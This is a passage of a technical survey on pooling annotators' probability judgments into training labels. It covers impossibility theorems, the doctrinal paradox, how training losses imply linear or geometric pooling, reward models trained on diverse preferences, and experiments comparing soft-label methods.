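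If annotators have different networks in mind, their geometric pool fits a network that contains every line found in any of theirs. A linear pool generally needs lines between all attributes, even when the annotators share a simple network. With 20 yes/no attributes, this can mean storing about a million probabilities instead of a few for each attribute.

### Pooling answers to conditional questions

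One apparent solution is to pool separately at each step of a form. Annotators could first give the probability that a response is accurate, then the probability that it is helpful if accurate and if inaccurate. Pennock and Wellman show that the result of averaging each answer depends on the order of the questions. Applied to such a form, their numbers are:

| | First annotator | Second annotator | Average |
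|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Helpful, if accurate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Helpful, if inaccurate | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

Multiplying the average answers gives "accurate and helpful" a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the form asks about helpfulness first and the annotators' opinions don't change, the same calculation gives 0.333. Averaging their probabilities for "accurate and helpful" directly gives 0.36.

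Other rules for pooling the answers don't help. Pennock and Wellman prove that no non-dictatorial rule can preserve unanimity, work separately within each conditional question and also give the same result in every order. Requiring the same result in every order creates two conflicting demands, because an attribute can come first or last. When it comes first, its pooled probability must not depend on the details of the other attributes, as with linear pooling. When it comes last, pooling after learning the other attributes must match pooling before, as external Bayesianity requires.

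### Accidental and structural independence

Dietrich and List doubt that pooling rules should preserve independence in general, because an independence can be accidental and reflect no insight into how the events are connected. For example, if someone gives each rating on a 6-point scale a probability of 1/6, then "an even rating" and "a rating of at least 5" are independent, since 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. That is a coincidence of arithmetic, and a pool loses nothing of value by breaking it. Dietrich and List would preserve only independencies that come from the structure of causal connections.

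This reply largely answers Genest and Wagner's theorem, which requires a rule to preserve even coincidental independence. It is less effective against the example of accuracy and concision. An annotator may judge these independent because accuracy depends on the facts and concision on the number of words. If all annotators have that reason, the dependence in the linear pool contradicts a shared judgment that they have grounds for.

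Keeping structural independencies requires knowing the structure, and annotators may disagree about that too. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) proposed pooling the causal diagrams first and the probabilities afterwards. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, restate their impossibility theorem for the first step. With three or more variables, no rule can do all of the following:

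- accept every possible set of causal diagrams without loops;
- always return a diagram without loops;
- decide each arrow only by whether the individuals include it, with no bias for or against arrows;
- avoid making one person a dictator.

Majority voting can create loops. Suppose one person draws arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z, another from Y to Z and from Z to X, and a third from Z to X and from X to Y. Each arrow gets two of the three votes, so the majority keeps all three, and they form a loop. Zennaro and Ivanovska give up the third condition. They consider the arrows in a fixed order, starting with those closest to the variable they want to predict, and leave out any arrow that would complete a loop.

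The theorem matters less when annotators agree on the causal diagram, which seems likely for a few simple attributes. That agreement also settles the order of conditional questions, since causes come before effects. In the helpfulness example, a developer could pool "accurate" and "concise" separately, then pool the probabilities of "helpful" for each combination. Accuracy and concision would stay independent, with a probability of 0.25 that a response is both. The developer needs the diagram as well as the annotators' probabilities, because the same probabilities could fit arrows in the opposite direction.

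### Majorities that contradict themselves

Composite labels cause a different problem when developers reduce probabilities to yes or no. Suppose a guideline defines a response as acceptable if it is both accurate and harmless, and three annotators judge one response:

| | Accurate | Harmless | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | yes | yes | yes |
| Second annotator | yes | no | no |
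| Third annotator | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Linear pool | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each annotator is consistent, but majority voting labels the response accurate, harmless and unacceptable, a combination the guideline rules out. This is the doctrinal paradox. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, present the same pattern with abstract propositions and show that averaging removes the contradiction. The averaged probabilities, 2/3 for accurate, 2/3 for harmless and 1/3 for acceptable, are coherent because they describe a response with a one-third chance each of being both accurate and harmless, only accurate, and only harmless.

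If a developer turns every pooled probability above 1/2 into "yes" and the others into "no", the contradiction returns, because the labels are again "yes" for each attribute and "no" for both together. The same happens with a threshold of 0.9 if a response has a probability of 0.92 for each attribute and 0.85 for both. No threshold below 1 guarantees consistent labels, because two attributes can each have a probability just above the threshold while their joint probability is just below it.

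A single annotator's probabilities can produce the same contradiction without pooling. If an annotator gives "accurate" and "harmless" 0.7 each and treats them as independent, "acceptable" gets 0.49. A threshold of 1/2 then labels the response accurate and harmless but not acceptable. Geometric pooling doesn't help if all annotators report these numbers, because it leaves a unanimous report unchanged. The developer can avoid the contradiction by keeping the probabilities, or by applying the threshold only to the two attributes and deriving "acceptable" from the results.

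Rounding can also make comparisons between responses inconsistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, from best to worst. The linear pool gives a probability of 2/3 to each of "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". These probabilities are coherent because they follow from giving each ranking a probability of 1/3. Rounding each of them to 1 creates a cycle that no set of rewards can reproduce.

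Dietrich and List show that eventwise independence and unanimity preservation lead to linear pooling for probabilities, while corresponding requirements for yes/no verdicts on logically connected questions allow only dictatorships. A weighted average of zeros and ones is guaranteed to be zero or one only if a single annotator has all the weight.

Pooled probabilities can still be manipulated, as yes/no verdicts can. Dietrich and List (2023) prove that, beyond a single yes/no question, any non-dictatorial rule that preserves unanimity lets someone move a pooled probability towards their own by misreporting. Linear pooling allows this even for one question. In the accuracy example, the annotator who believes 0.6 could report 0.1, which would lower the linear pool from 0.767 to 0.6. The median would stay at 0.8. Thresholds may make misreporting more tempting, since a small shift can change the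 final label.

### Pooling the premises first

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, propose treating some events as premises. The pooled probability of each premise depends only on the annotators' probabilities for that premise. The pooled probability of any other event must be coherent with those of the premises, but it may also depend on what the annotators reported for different events.

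In the doctrinal paradox, the premises are "accurate" and "harmless", each with a pooled probability of 2/3. Multiplying them gives "acceptable" a probability of 4/9, or about 0.44, whereas the linear pool gives 1/3. Multiplication assumes that the premises are independent. Dietrich and List allow for an estimated correlation between them, which may itself come from pooling the correlations in the annotators' opinions. Two premises with probabilities of 2/3 can have any joint probability from 1/3 to 2/3:

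| Correlation between the premises | Probability of "acceptable" |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 4/9 |
| 0.25 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 |

The linear pool is therefore at the bottom of the range. The hard labels in the example can't help estimate the correlation, because the premises can't vary together for an annotator who is certain about both. The developer would need probabilities or data from other responses. Multiplying the pooled premises gives 4/9, which is still below 1/2, so the labels remain inconsistent if the developer then applies a threshold to all three.

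Whether to pool the premises first depends on what the annotators are judging. If accuracy and harmlessness are matters of fact, the annotators' separate votes on them carry more information than their votes on acceptability. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on each premise, their errors are independent, and each premise has a prior probability of 0.5. A two-to-one vote in favor of each premise then gives each a probability of 0.8. If the premises are independent, the response is acceptable with probability 0.64, even though two of the three annotators call it unacceptable. If the labels instead express what each annotator would personally accept, the right answer is 1/3, because only one of the three would accept the response.

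The contrast is sharper with three premises. Suppose the guideline also requires a response to be concise, and each annotator rejects a different premise. All three annotators then find the response unacceptable. The linear pool gives "acceptable" a probability of 0, but it gives each premise 2/3, and multiplying these gives 8/27, or about 0.30. Dietrich and List note that agreement on a conclusion may be spurious when people reach it for different reasons. Under the 80% assumption, the probability is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, so the response is slightly more likely than not to be acceptable, even though everyone rejected it. For a question of taste, overruling a unanimous rejection in this way would be hard to justify.

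Someone also has to choose the premises. Dietrich and List suggest starting with events that seem basic, but admit that there is no purely formal criterion for identifying them. For example, "accurate" could be treated as a conclusion from "the dates are right" and "the names are right", and pooling those first could give a different result. They also prove that, when the premises have certain logical connections, their conditions require linear pooling for each premise, with the same weights across premises.

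### Pooled probabilities on a grid

Yes/no verdicts are an extreme case of rounding because they allow only probabilities of 0 and 1. A finer scale, such as steps of 10%, doesn't avoid the dictatorship result. Bradley and Wagner show in *Realistic opinion aggregation* (2012) that if probabilities must come from a finite set, the only rules that satisfy conditions similar to those for linear pooling are dictatorships.

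*Arithmetic Probability Pooling* (Wagner, 2014) gives exact conditions. The grid must contain 0, $1-x$ for every value $x$ it contains, and the sum of any two of its values when that sum is at most 1. A finite grid meets these conditions only if its values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. There must be at least three categories, and both the annotators' probabilities and the pooled ones must lie on the grid.

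The proof is similar to the one for linear pooling. Suppose the grid has steps of $1/m$. Eventwise independence and unanimity preservation again mean that the annotators' contributions add up. Each time annotator $i$ raises the probability of an event by one step, the pooled probability rises by a fixed amount $s_i$. To stay on the grid, $s_i$ must be zero or a whole number of steps. If all annotators go from 0 to 1, the pool must do so as well, which requires

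$$m(s_1+\dots+s_n)=1.$$

The amounts therefore add up to a single step. One annotator contributes all of it and the others contribute nothing, so that annotator is a dictator. If the rule need not preserve unanimity, the only other possibility is that it returns the same distribution whatever the annotators report.

In the rating example, the annotators report (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), both in steps of 0.1, but their average is (0.35, 0.30, 0.35). Rounding both values of 0.35 up gives a total of 1.1, and rounding both down gives 0.9. A developer could round down and add the missing 0.1 to rating 2, which treats the ends of the scale equally. But the result, (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), gives rating 2 a probability of 0.4 even though both annotators gave it 0.3.

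The theorem applies when the pooled label must be on the same scale as the reports, most commonly because the dataset gives each item a single final category. With three or more categories, any rule that satisfies both requirements is dictatorial. A majority vote on one yes/no question is exempt because it has only two categories. Coarse reports alone do not cause the problem. If annotators use a slider with 10% steps, or choose between yes, no and unsure, the developer can still average their answers and store 0.35.

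Projects that publish the median grade face the same limit. If three annotators give grades of 1, 3 and 5, the median is 3. If the first annotator changes their grade from 1 to 5, the median becomes 5, even though only the second annotator chose 3 in both cases. The median therefore violates eventwise independence. This is probably a reasonable tradeoff on an ordered scale, because it lets the result reflect how far the other grades are from 3.

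Wagner (2009), in *Allocation Aggregation for a Finite Valuation Domain*, remarks that in practice only finitely many values are ever available. This is true even of probabilities stored on a computer. The theorem holds for any step size, but larger steps cause larger rounding errors. Rounding to whole percentages usually moves a pooled probability by no more than half a percentage point, while rounding to a hard label can move it by almost 50 points. A developer who needs coarse labels can limit the error by training on the unrounded pool and rounding only the published version.

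### The rules compared

In the table, at least two annotators have positive weight, and there are at least five categories. Except in the row on hard labels, every annotator gives every category a probability above zero. $P_0$ is the calibrating function of multiplicative pooling.

| Property | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventwise independence | Yes | No | No |
| Same result if categories merge before or after pooling | Yes | No | No |
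| Same result if a category is deleted before or after pooling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity preservation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uniform reports give a uniform pool | Yes | Yes | Only if $P_0$ is uniform |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | No |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | No | No | Yes |
| Preserves every shared independence | No | No | No |
| Keeps attributes independent if all annotators hold all of them independent | No | Yes | If $P_0$ does too |
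| Keeps a shared Markov network | No | Yes | If $P_0$ fits it |
| Accepts any set of hard labels without smoothing | Yes | No | No |
| No annotator can gain by misreporting | No | No | No |
| Labels always consistent after a threshold of 1/2 | No | No | No |
| Pool stays on the annotators' grid | No | No | No |

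## How the training loss chooses a pooling rule

Developers can train on several labels per item without ever merging them. Suppose seven of ten annotators call a response accurate, and the training set contains ten copies of the response, each with one annotator's hard label. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If the model gives "accurate" a probability of $q$, the ten losses add up to

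$$-7\log q - 3\log(1-q).$$

The total loss on ten copies of a response, seven with one label and three with the other, is ten times the loss on a single copy with the soft label (0.7, 0.3), so both training sets push the model towards $q=0.7$. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) describes such vote shares as the typical soft-label target. The only effect of keeping the labels separate is that a response with ten labels has ten times the influence of a response with one.

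### Cross-entropy and squared error

The same thing happens when annotators report probabilities. The cross-entropy of a prediction $Q$ against annotator $i$'s distribution is $-\sum_k P_i(k)\log Q(k)$. Averaging over the annotators gives

$$-\sum_i w_i\sum_k P_i(k)\log Q(k) = -\sum_k \bar P(k)\log Q(k),$$

where $\bar P$ is the linear pool. The model therefore receives the same training signal as if someone had pooled the reports first.

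To see which prediction minimizes this loss, Koliander and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}.$$

$D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the average extra log loss from predicting $Q$ when the categories occur with the probabilities in $P$. It is zero if $Q$ equals $P$ and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy against $\bar P$ is $D(\bar P\,\|\,Q)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $Q$, so the cross-entropy is lowest when $Q$ equals $\bar P$.

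Squared error, also called Brier error, leads to the same pool. For each category,

$$\sum_i w_i\big(P_i(k)-Q(k)\big)^2=\big(\bar P(k)-Q(k)\big)^2+\sum_i w_i\big(P_i(k)-\bar P(k)\big)^2.$$

The last term measures how much the annotators disagree, which training cannot change. The rest is zero when $Q$ equals the linear pool.

Cross-entropy and squared error both come from proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Any such rule gives the linear pool $\bar P$ when annotators' distributions serve as targets, because the average of the expected scores under those distributions is the expected score under $\bar P$, and the best forecast is then $\bar P$ itself. Switching from one loss to the other can change how well training goes, but it doesn't change the pooling rule.

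### Reversing the divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and swapping its two distributions changes the result. Training against the average of $D(Q\,\|\,P_i)$, usually called the reverse divergence, gives the geometric pool. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) has a short proof for equal weights, which also works for unequal ones. Let $G$ be the geometric pool and $Z$ the sum of the weighted geometric averages before rescaling. Then

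$$\sum_i w_i D(Q\,\|\,P_i)=\sum_k Q(k)\log\frac{Q(k)}{P_1(k)^{w_1}\cdots P_n(k)^{w_n}}=D(Q\,\|\,G)-\log Z.$$

Only $D(Q\,\|\,G)$ depends on $Q$, and it is zero when $Q$ equals $G$.

In the accuracy example, the average losses over the three annotators are:

| Prediction for "accurate" | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.767 (linear pool) | 0.5433 | 0.0156 | 0.0468 |
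| 0.791 (geometric pool) | 0.5450 | 0.0161 | 0.0450 |
| 0.982 (multiplicative pool) | 0.9491 | 0.0618 | 0.2131 |

The linear pool has the lowest cross-entropy and squared error, and the geometric pool has the lowest reverse divergence. The differences between these two pools are small because the annotators roughly agree, and training noise could easily hide those differences. The multiplicative pool does badly on all three losses. When all annotators report the same distribution, each loss is lowest at that distribution, so none of the losses favors a pool that is more confident than the annotators.

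Cross-entropy is high when the model gives a low probability to something an annotator thinks likely, so the prediction has to give some probability to every annotator's likely answers. The reverse divergence is high when the model gives a substantial probability to something an annotator thinks very unlikely, which is why the geometric pool in the rating example favours rating 2. When hard labels conflict, the reverse divergence is infinite for every prediction, because every answer has zero probability under at least one label.

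Papers disagree about which divergence is "forward" and which is "reverse". *Waste Not, Want Not* calls $D(Q\,\|\,P_i)$ "forward", while Koliander and colleagues call it "reverse". *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) follows the second usage when it averages a classifier's yes/no predictions for similar people, where the forward divergence gives an average of probabilities and the reverse divergence gives an average of logits. Developers can avoid confusion by checking which distribution comes first in the formula.

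### Scoring the annotators instead of the model

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, by Neyman and Roughgarden, matches each proper scoring rule to a pooling rule. It pairs the quadratic score, which corresponds to squared error, with linear pooling, and the logarithmic score with geometric pooling. This seems at first to contradict the result for cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

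On a yes/no question, an expert who reports $p$ receives one score if the answer is yes and another if it is no. The difference between the two is $4p-2$ under the quadratic score and the log-odds of $p$ under the logarithmic score. Neyman and Roughgarden choose the pooled forecast whose difference equals the weighted average of the experts' differences. The quadratic score therefore leads to a weighted average of the probabilities, and the logarithmic score leads to geometric pooling.

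They justify this by imagining a contractor who pays each expert the expert's weight times the expert's score. A client pays the contractor by the same scoring rule for a single forecast. The matching pool gives the contractor the highest guaranteed profit, and that profit is the same whatever happens. In the accuracy example with the logarithmic score, a contractor who submits the geometric pool makes a profit of 0.045 whether or not the response is accurate. A contractor who submits the linear pool makes 0.154 if the response is inaccurate but only 0.014 if it is accurate.

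The two results differ because the annotators have different roles. In training, the loss treats their distributions as the truth and scores the model's prediction against them, so the pool is the second argument of $D(P_i\,\|\,Q)$. In Neyman and Roughgarden's setting, the rule scores the annotators' reports. The pool is the distribution that, if true, would make those reports least wrong on average, so it is the first argument of $D(Q\,\|\,P_i)$. Squared error is symmetric, so both roles lead to linear pooling. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022) draws the same distinction between labels and predictions. Under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the central label is an average of probabilities, but the central prediction is an average of log-probabilities.

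Neyman and Roughgarden's result is therefore more useful for combining several finished forecasts than for training on labels. It also helps developers choose weights, because the pool's score is a concave function of the weights when the pool matches the scoring rule, so gradient methods can learn good weights from past items with known answers. The guarantee for this procedure requires bounded scores, so it does not cover the logarithmic score unless the developer keeps forecasts away from 0 and 1.

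### Temperature

A simple adjustment turns the geometric pool into the multiplicative one. With equal weights and a uniform calibrating function,

$$P_1(k)\cdots P_n(k)=\Big(\big(P_1(k)\cdots P_n(k)\big)^{1/n}\Big)^n,$$

so the multiplicative pool is the geometric pool raised to the power $n$ and rescaled. In the accuracy example, the geometric pool has odds of 3.78, and cubing them gives the 54 of the multiplicative pool.

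Developers already make this kind of adjustment when they set a temperature. Dividing a network's logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. Applied to the geometric pool of three annotators, it gives:

| Temperature | Probability of "accurate" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.660 |
| 1 (geometric pool) | 0.791 |
| 1/2 | 0.935 |
| 1/3 (multiplicative pool) | 0.982 |

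Temperature scaling chooses $T$ by minimizing log loss on examples outside the training set. If those examples have known answers, $T$ serves the same purpose as the multiplier $a$ that *Calibrate, Don't Curate* fits to the summed log-odds, with $a = 1/(nT)$. But a temperature cannot correct for the base rate, because that requires adding a different amount to each category's logit.

Changing the temperature also leaves the order of the categories unchanged, so the geometric and multiplicative pools always agree on the most probable one. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested temperature scaling on Gemma-2-9B, a language model used to judge which of two responses was better. The scaling made the model's probabilities more accurate, while agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.7%.

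### One reward model or several

For pairwise reward models, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) writes the standard loss as

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{other}}),$$

where $\sigma$ converts a reward gap into a Bradley-Terry probability. The loss is therefore the cross-entropy of that probability. Suppose annotator $i$ prefers response A to response B with probability $p_i$, and a developer trains one shared model on everyone's choices. The best reward gap satisfies $\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$, so

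$$r_A-r_B=\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

A shared model trained on all the annotators' labels learns the log-odds of their average probability, which is linear pooling. If the developer instead trains a separate model for each annotator, each model learns that annotator's log-odds, and averaging the models' scores gives the average log-odds, which is geometric pooling.

The two can disagree about which response is better. Suppose one annotator almost always prefers A and two others moderately prefer B:

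| | Probability of preferring A | Reward gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| Second annotator | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Third annotator | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| One shared model | 0.463 | −0.15 |
| Average of three models | 0.647 | 0.61 |

Reinforcement learning would favour B with the shared model and A with the averaged ones. Neither developer would have explicitly chosen a pooling rule. *PEBS* (2026) points out that a model trained on pooled data fits the average rater, who may not match any individual annotator. Here the shared model predicts a nearly even split, although all three annotators have a clear preference.

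Like any geometric pool, the averaged models are sensitive to extreme probabilities. If the first annotator's probability were 0.999, the average gap would rise from 0.61 to 1.38. For an annotator who chose A every time, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and the learned gap would depend on when training stopped and on any penalty for large rewards. The shared model's best-fitting gap is finite as long as some annotators choose B.

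A developer also needs to know who made each choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the ranking by average reward can't be learned without information about the annotators. In the example, if all three annotators had preferred A with a probability of 0.463, the anonymous choices would look the same, but the average reward gap would be −0.15 instead of 0.61. Knowing the annotators' identities may still not be enough when each person makes few choices. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, which is too few to fit a model for every user.

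A shared model can match the average probability exactly for one pair, but not always for several pairs at once. Suppose one annotator prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, and another is indifferent among the three. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first annotator prefers A to C with probability 0.988. The average probabilities are 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.744 for A over C. Rewards that match the first two averages imply 0.845 for A over C. Trained equally on all three pairs, the shared model predicts about 0.66, 0.66 and 0.79.

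Averaged rewards have no such conflict because reward gaps add up for each annotator and therefore also on average. *MiCRo* (2025) keeps the linear pool but gives up the single reward. It treats the population as a mixture of groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, and averages the groups' probabilities. (Direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, raises the same question of what to average.)

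### Graded comparisons

Annotators often say how much better one response is, for example on a scale from −3 (B is much better) to 3 (A is much better). *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) finds that the losses in several published training pipelines reduce these grades to two or three categories and then average them. One kind of loss, used for Llama 2 and Llama 3, for example, drops grades near zero and uses the share of the remaining annotators who favour A. Another kind, from the WebGPT project, keeps ties and counts each as half a vote.

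Suppose four annotators give grades of 3, 1, 0 and −1. Counting the tie as half a vote gives a target of 0.625 for A, and dropping the tie gives 0.667. Dropping the slight preferences as well leaves only the 3, so the target becomes 1. All three targets are linear pools of hard labels, but they pool different labels. The choice of threshold matters more here than most choices of annotator weights would.

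Kagrecha and colleagues asked whether a better use of the grades would reduce the number of annotators needed. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The task was to predict the distribution of answers from 19 of the workers, using answers from up to 20 others. They compared two methods:

- Regularized averaging mixes the observed shares with a fixed distribution, the average over all questions.
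- Supervised learning trains a small neural network to predict the 19 workers' distribution from the other workers' answers.

They scored both methods with a loss that accounts for the order of the ratings, then repeated the comparison after converting the answers to 5-point and yes/no scales. With yes/no answers, the network needed about 17 people to match averaging the answers of 18. It needed 44% fewer people with 5-point answers and 54% fewer with 11-point answers. With losses modelled on reward-model training instead, the reductions were 29% for 5-point answers and 36% for 11-point answers.

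Averaging satisfies eventwise independence, so its estimate of the share of people who answer "at most 0" depends only on whether each worker answered at most 0. The network can also use how far below or above 0 the answers were. If a worker usually gives harsh grades, a −1 from that worker may suggest that most others will give positive grades. Yes/no answers don't include this information, which is why the network gains so little on that scale.

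The network needs extra answers for training, which reduces the savings. For 10,000 questions on a 5-point scale, Kagrecha and colleagues estimate that averaging with 20 people needs 200,000 answers. The network would need 160,000, with 140,000 from 14 people answering every question and 20,000 from 20 more people answering 1,000 training questions. This makes the saving 20% rather than 29%.

This is good evidence that averaging wastes graded feedback when the same people answer every question and the aim is to estimate a population's views. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because the questions were not comparisons between AI responses, the dataset had no missing answers, and the researchers trained no reward model. In an ordinary annotation project, each worker sees only a fraction of the items, so a network would have less opportunity to learn which workers rate harshly.

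### Rewards that recover a population share

Training can also aim at a population share when each item has only one label. Li and colleagues trained language models to compare two responses, A and B, and state the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers B. For items with a single yes/no label $y$, where 1 means the annotator prefers B, they used reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. The Brier reward for a stated probability $p$ is $1-(p-y)^2$. The log reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave the observed label, with $p$ limited to between 0.001 and 0.999.

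If a share $s$ of the population prefers B, the expected Brier reward is

$$1-s(1-p)^2-(1-s)p^2 = 1-s(1-s)-(p-s)^2,$$

which is highest at $p=s$. The log reward also has its maximum there, apart from the limits at the ends. Li and colleagues prove that a model that maximizes either reward reports the true share for almost every item, and that answering at random or in an unreadable format lowers the expected reward. The target is the linear pool of the whole population's choices, even though the model never sees two labels for one item. It has to learn the shares from similar items.

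A reward that is not a proper scoring rule can produce a majority vote instead. Suppose the reward were $1-|p-y|$ and 70% of people preferred B. Reporting 0.7 would earn 0.58 on average, but reporting 1 would earn 0.7, so the model would learn to report 1 and leave out the minority's preference.

Li and colleagues compared the two rewards with supervised training on vote shares, using 50,000 labels for each method. The reinforcement learning data had 50,000 items with one label each, and the supervised data had 5,000 items with ten labels each. They then measured the mean squared error against vote shares on 1,000 new items with ten labels each:

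| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, from its logits | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Supervised training on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |

The Brier reward did best for both models. In theory the log reward has almost the same optimum, so the gap probably comes from training. Li and colleagues suspect that the log reward's heavy penalties for confident mistakes make learning unstable. Temperature scaling, which takes much less compute, also did better than the log reward for both models. Li and colleagues also conclude that a labeling budget is better spent on one label each for many items than on ten labels each for fewer items. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how the labels were spread, because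 the two groups also differed in training method.

Even the best model was far from recovering the shares. An error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, and sampling noise in ten labels can account for at most 0.025 of that error. Li and colleagues generated the labels for both training and this test by prompting another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with randomly chosen personas. They also tested on 1,000 items, each judged by three people. The Gemma model with the Brier reward agreed with the human majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, but agreement with a majority doesn't show whether the model's probabilities match the share of people who hold each view.

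## Experiments on pooled soft labels and pooled judge distributions

Collins and colleagues pooled the probabilities that about six annotators gave for each of 1,000 photographs, most of which earlier annotators had disagreed about. They filled in any probability an annotator had left unassigned, then took the plain average, which is linear pooling. They compared the result with CIFAR-10H, a 2019 dataset that covers the same photographs. Its soft labels are vote shares from an average of 51 annotators per image, who each picked one category.

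The experiment trained three designs of image-recognition network and varied the labels on 900 images. The table gives the average cross-entropy on held-out images, where lower is better. In the last two rows, the network was trained on one annotator's label at a time instead of pooled labels.

| Training labels | Loss against vote shares (3,000 images) | Loss against averaged probabilities (100 images) |
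|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 2.026 | 4.460 |
| Vote shares, 51 annotators | 1.325 | 2.558 |
| Averaged probabilities, 6 annotators | 1.369 | 2.591 |
| Separate votes, 51 annotators | 1.293 | 2.459 |
| Separate distributions, 6 annotators | 1.281 | 2.355 |

Soft labels clearly beat hard ones. Six distributions did about as well as 51 votes, with differences between the soft-label rows mostly within the margins of error (about 0.07 in the first column and 0.2 in the second). Pooled and separate labels also gave similar results, which is consistent with the earlier derivation that cross-entropy leads to the linear pool either way.

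In the second column, every method scored worse than 2.303, which is what a network would score by giving all ten categories a probability of 0.1, assuming natural logarithms. The networks must often have been confident and wrong on these images, although soft labels reduced the problem.

Needing 8.5 times fewer annotators also doesn't make a dataset 8.5 times cheaper, because each annotator takes considerably longer to give probabilities than to pick a category, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. They pooled labels only by averaging, so their experiment is evidence for using soft labels and asking annotators about their uncertainty, but not that linear pooling is better than other pooling rules.

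### Other ways of counting votes

Developers who have only hard labels can still choose how to turn votes into probabilities. The simplest option is to use vote shares. Collins and colleagues also mention smoothing the labels with a softmax. The effect depends on whether the softmax is applied to vote counts or vote shares.

If category $k$ gets $n_k$ of $n$ votes, a softmax of the counts gives

$$P(k) = c\,e^{n_k}.$$

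Each vote multiplies the chosen category's probability by $e$ before rescaling. This is multiplicative pooling of smoothed hard labels, where each annotator gives the chosen category $e$ times the probability of any other. A softmax of the vote shares instead gives $P(k)=c\,e^{n_k/n}$, which is geometric pooling of the same smoothed labels.

Bayesian annotation models, such as Dawid and Skene's, also multiply probabilities, but they estimate the strength of each vote from the data. The table compares the methods on yes/no votes. The Bayesian results are based on the assumptions that every annotator is right 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that both answers are equally likely before any votes are counted.

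| Method | Resembles | 2 of 2 votes | 7 of 10 votes | 35 of 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Linear | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Softmax of shares | Geometric | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Softmax of counts | Multiplicative | 0.88 | 0.98 | Over 0.999999 |
| Bayesian model | Multiplicative | 0.94 | 0.996 | Over 0.999999 |

With the two multiplicative methods, a larger panel gives a more confident label even when the split stays the same. For a question of taste, the label would show near unanimity despite a lasting 70–30 division.

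Either softmax is hard to justify unless a vote really should multiply a category's odds by $e$. For a yes/no question, this factor implies that annotators are right 73% of the time. With ten categories it implies only 23%, so a softmax of the shares turns even a unanimous vote into a probability of 0.23. A softmax of the counts gives 0.98 if six annotators agree. Smoothing with a softmax can therefore drastically flatten or sharpen a label, depending on whether its input is shares or counts.

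### Using stated confidence

*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds on the idea of asking a few annotators for more information. It uses two COVID-19 datasets. One has 3,221 tweets sorted into four stances towards vaccines, with one to three annotators per tweet. The other has 1,480 articles debunking false claims, sorted into ten topics, with one to six annotators per article. Both record how confident each annotator was. For tweets with low confidence, the researchers also collected second-choice stances, though not from the original annotators.

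Wu and colleagues converted each confidence score into a probability for the chosen category. On the tweets, a score of 5 became 1, a score of 4 became 0.9, and so on down to 0.6. The remaining probability went to the annotator's second choice, or was split equally among all the other categories if there was no second choice. They then averaged the annotators' distributions. The conversion is a judgment call, like assigning a probability to "unsure" in the 2026 study of handwritten digits, and they picked the scale that gave the best classifier.

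They trained a language model on each kind of label and tested it against a single correct category. The F1 score measures how well the model classifies, on a scale of 100, and counts all categories equally. Calibration error is the gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Training label | Tweets: F1 | Tweets: calibration error | Debunks: F1 | Debunks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
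| Majority vote | 70.2 | 0.237 | 67.1 | 0.211 |
| Average, with 0.7 on every chosen category | 71.0 | 0.171 | 68.2 | 0.160 |
| Dawid-Skene | 71.7 | 0.162 | 19.6 | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 0.198 | 69.0 | 0.190 |
| The same vote, with label smoothing | 68.8 | 0.167 | 68.8 | 0.096 |
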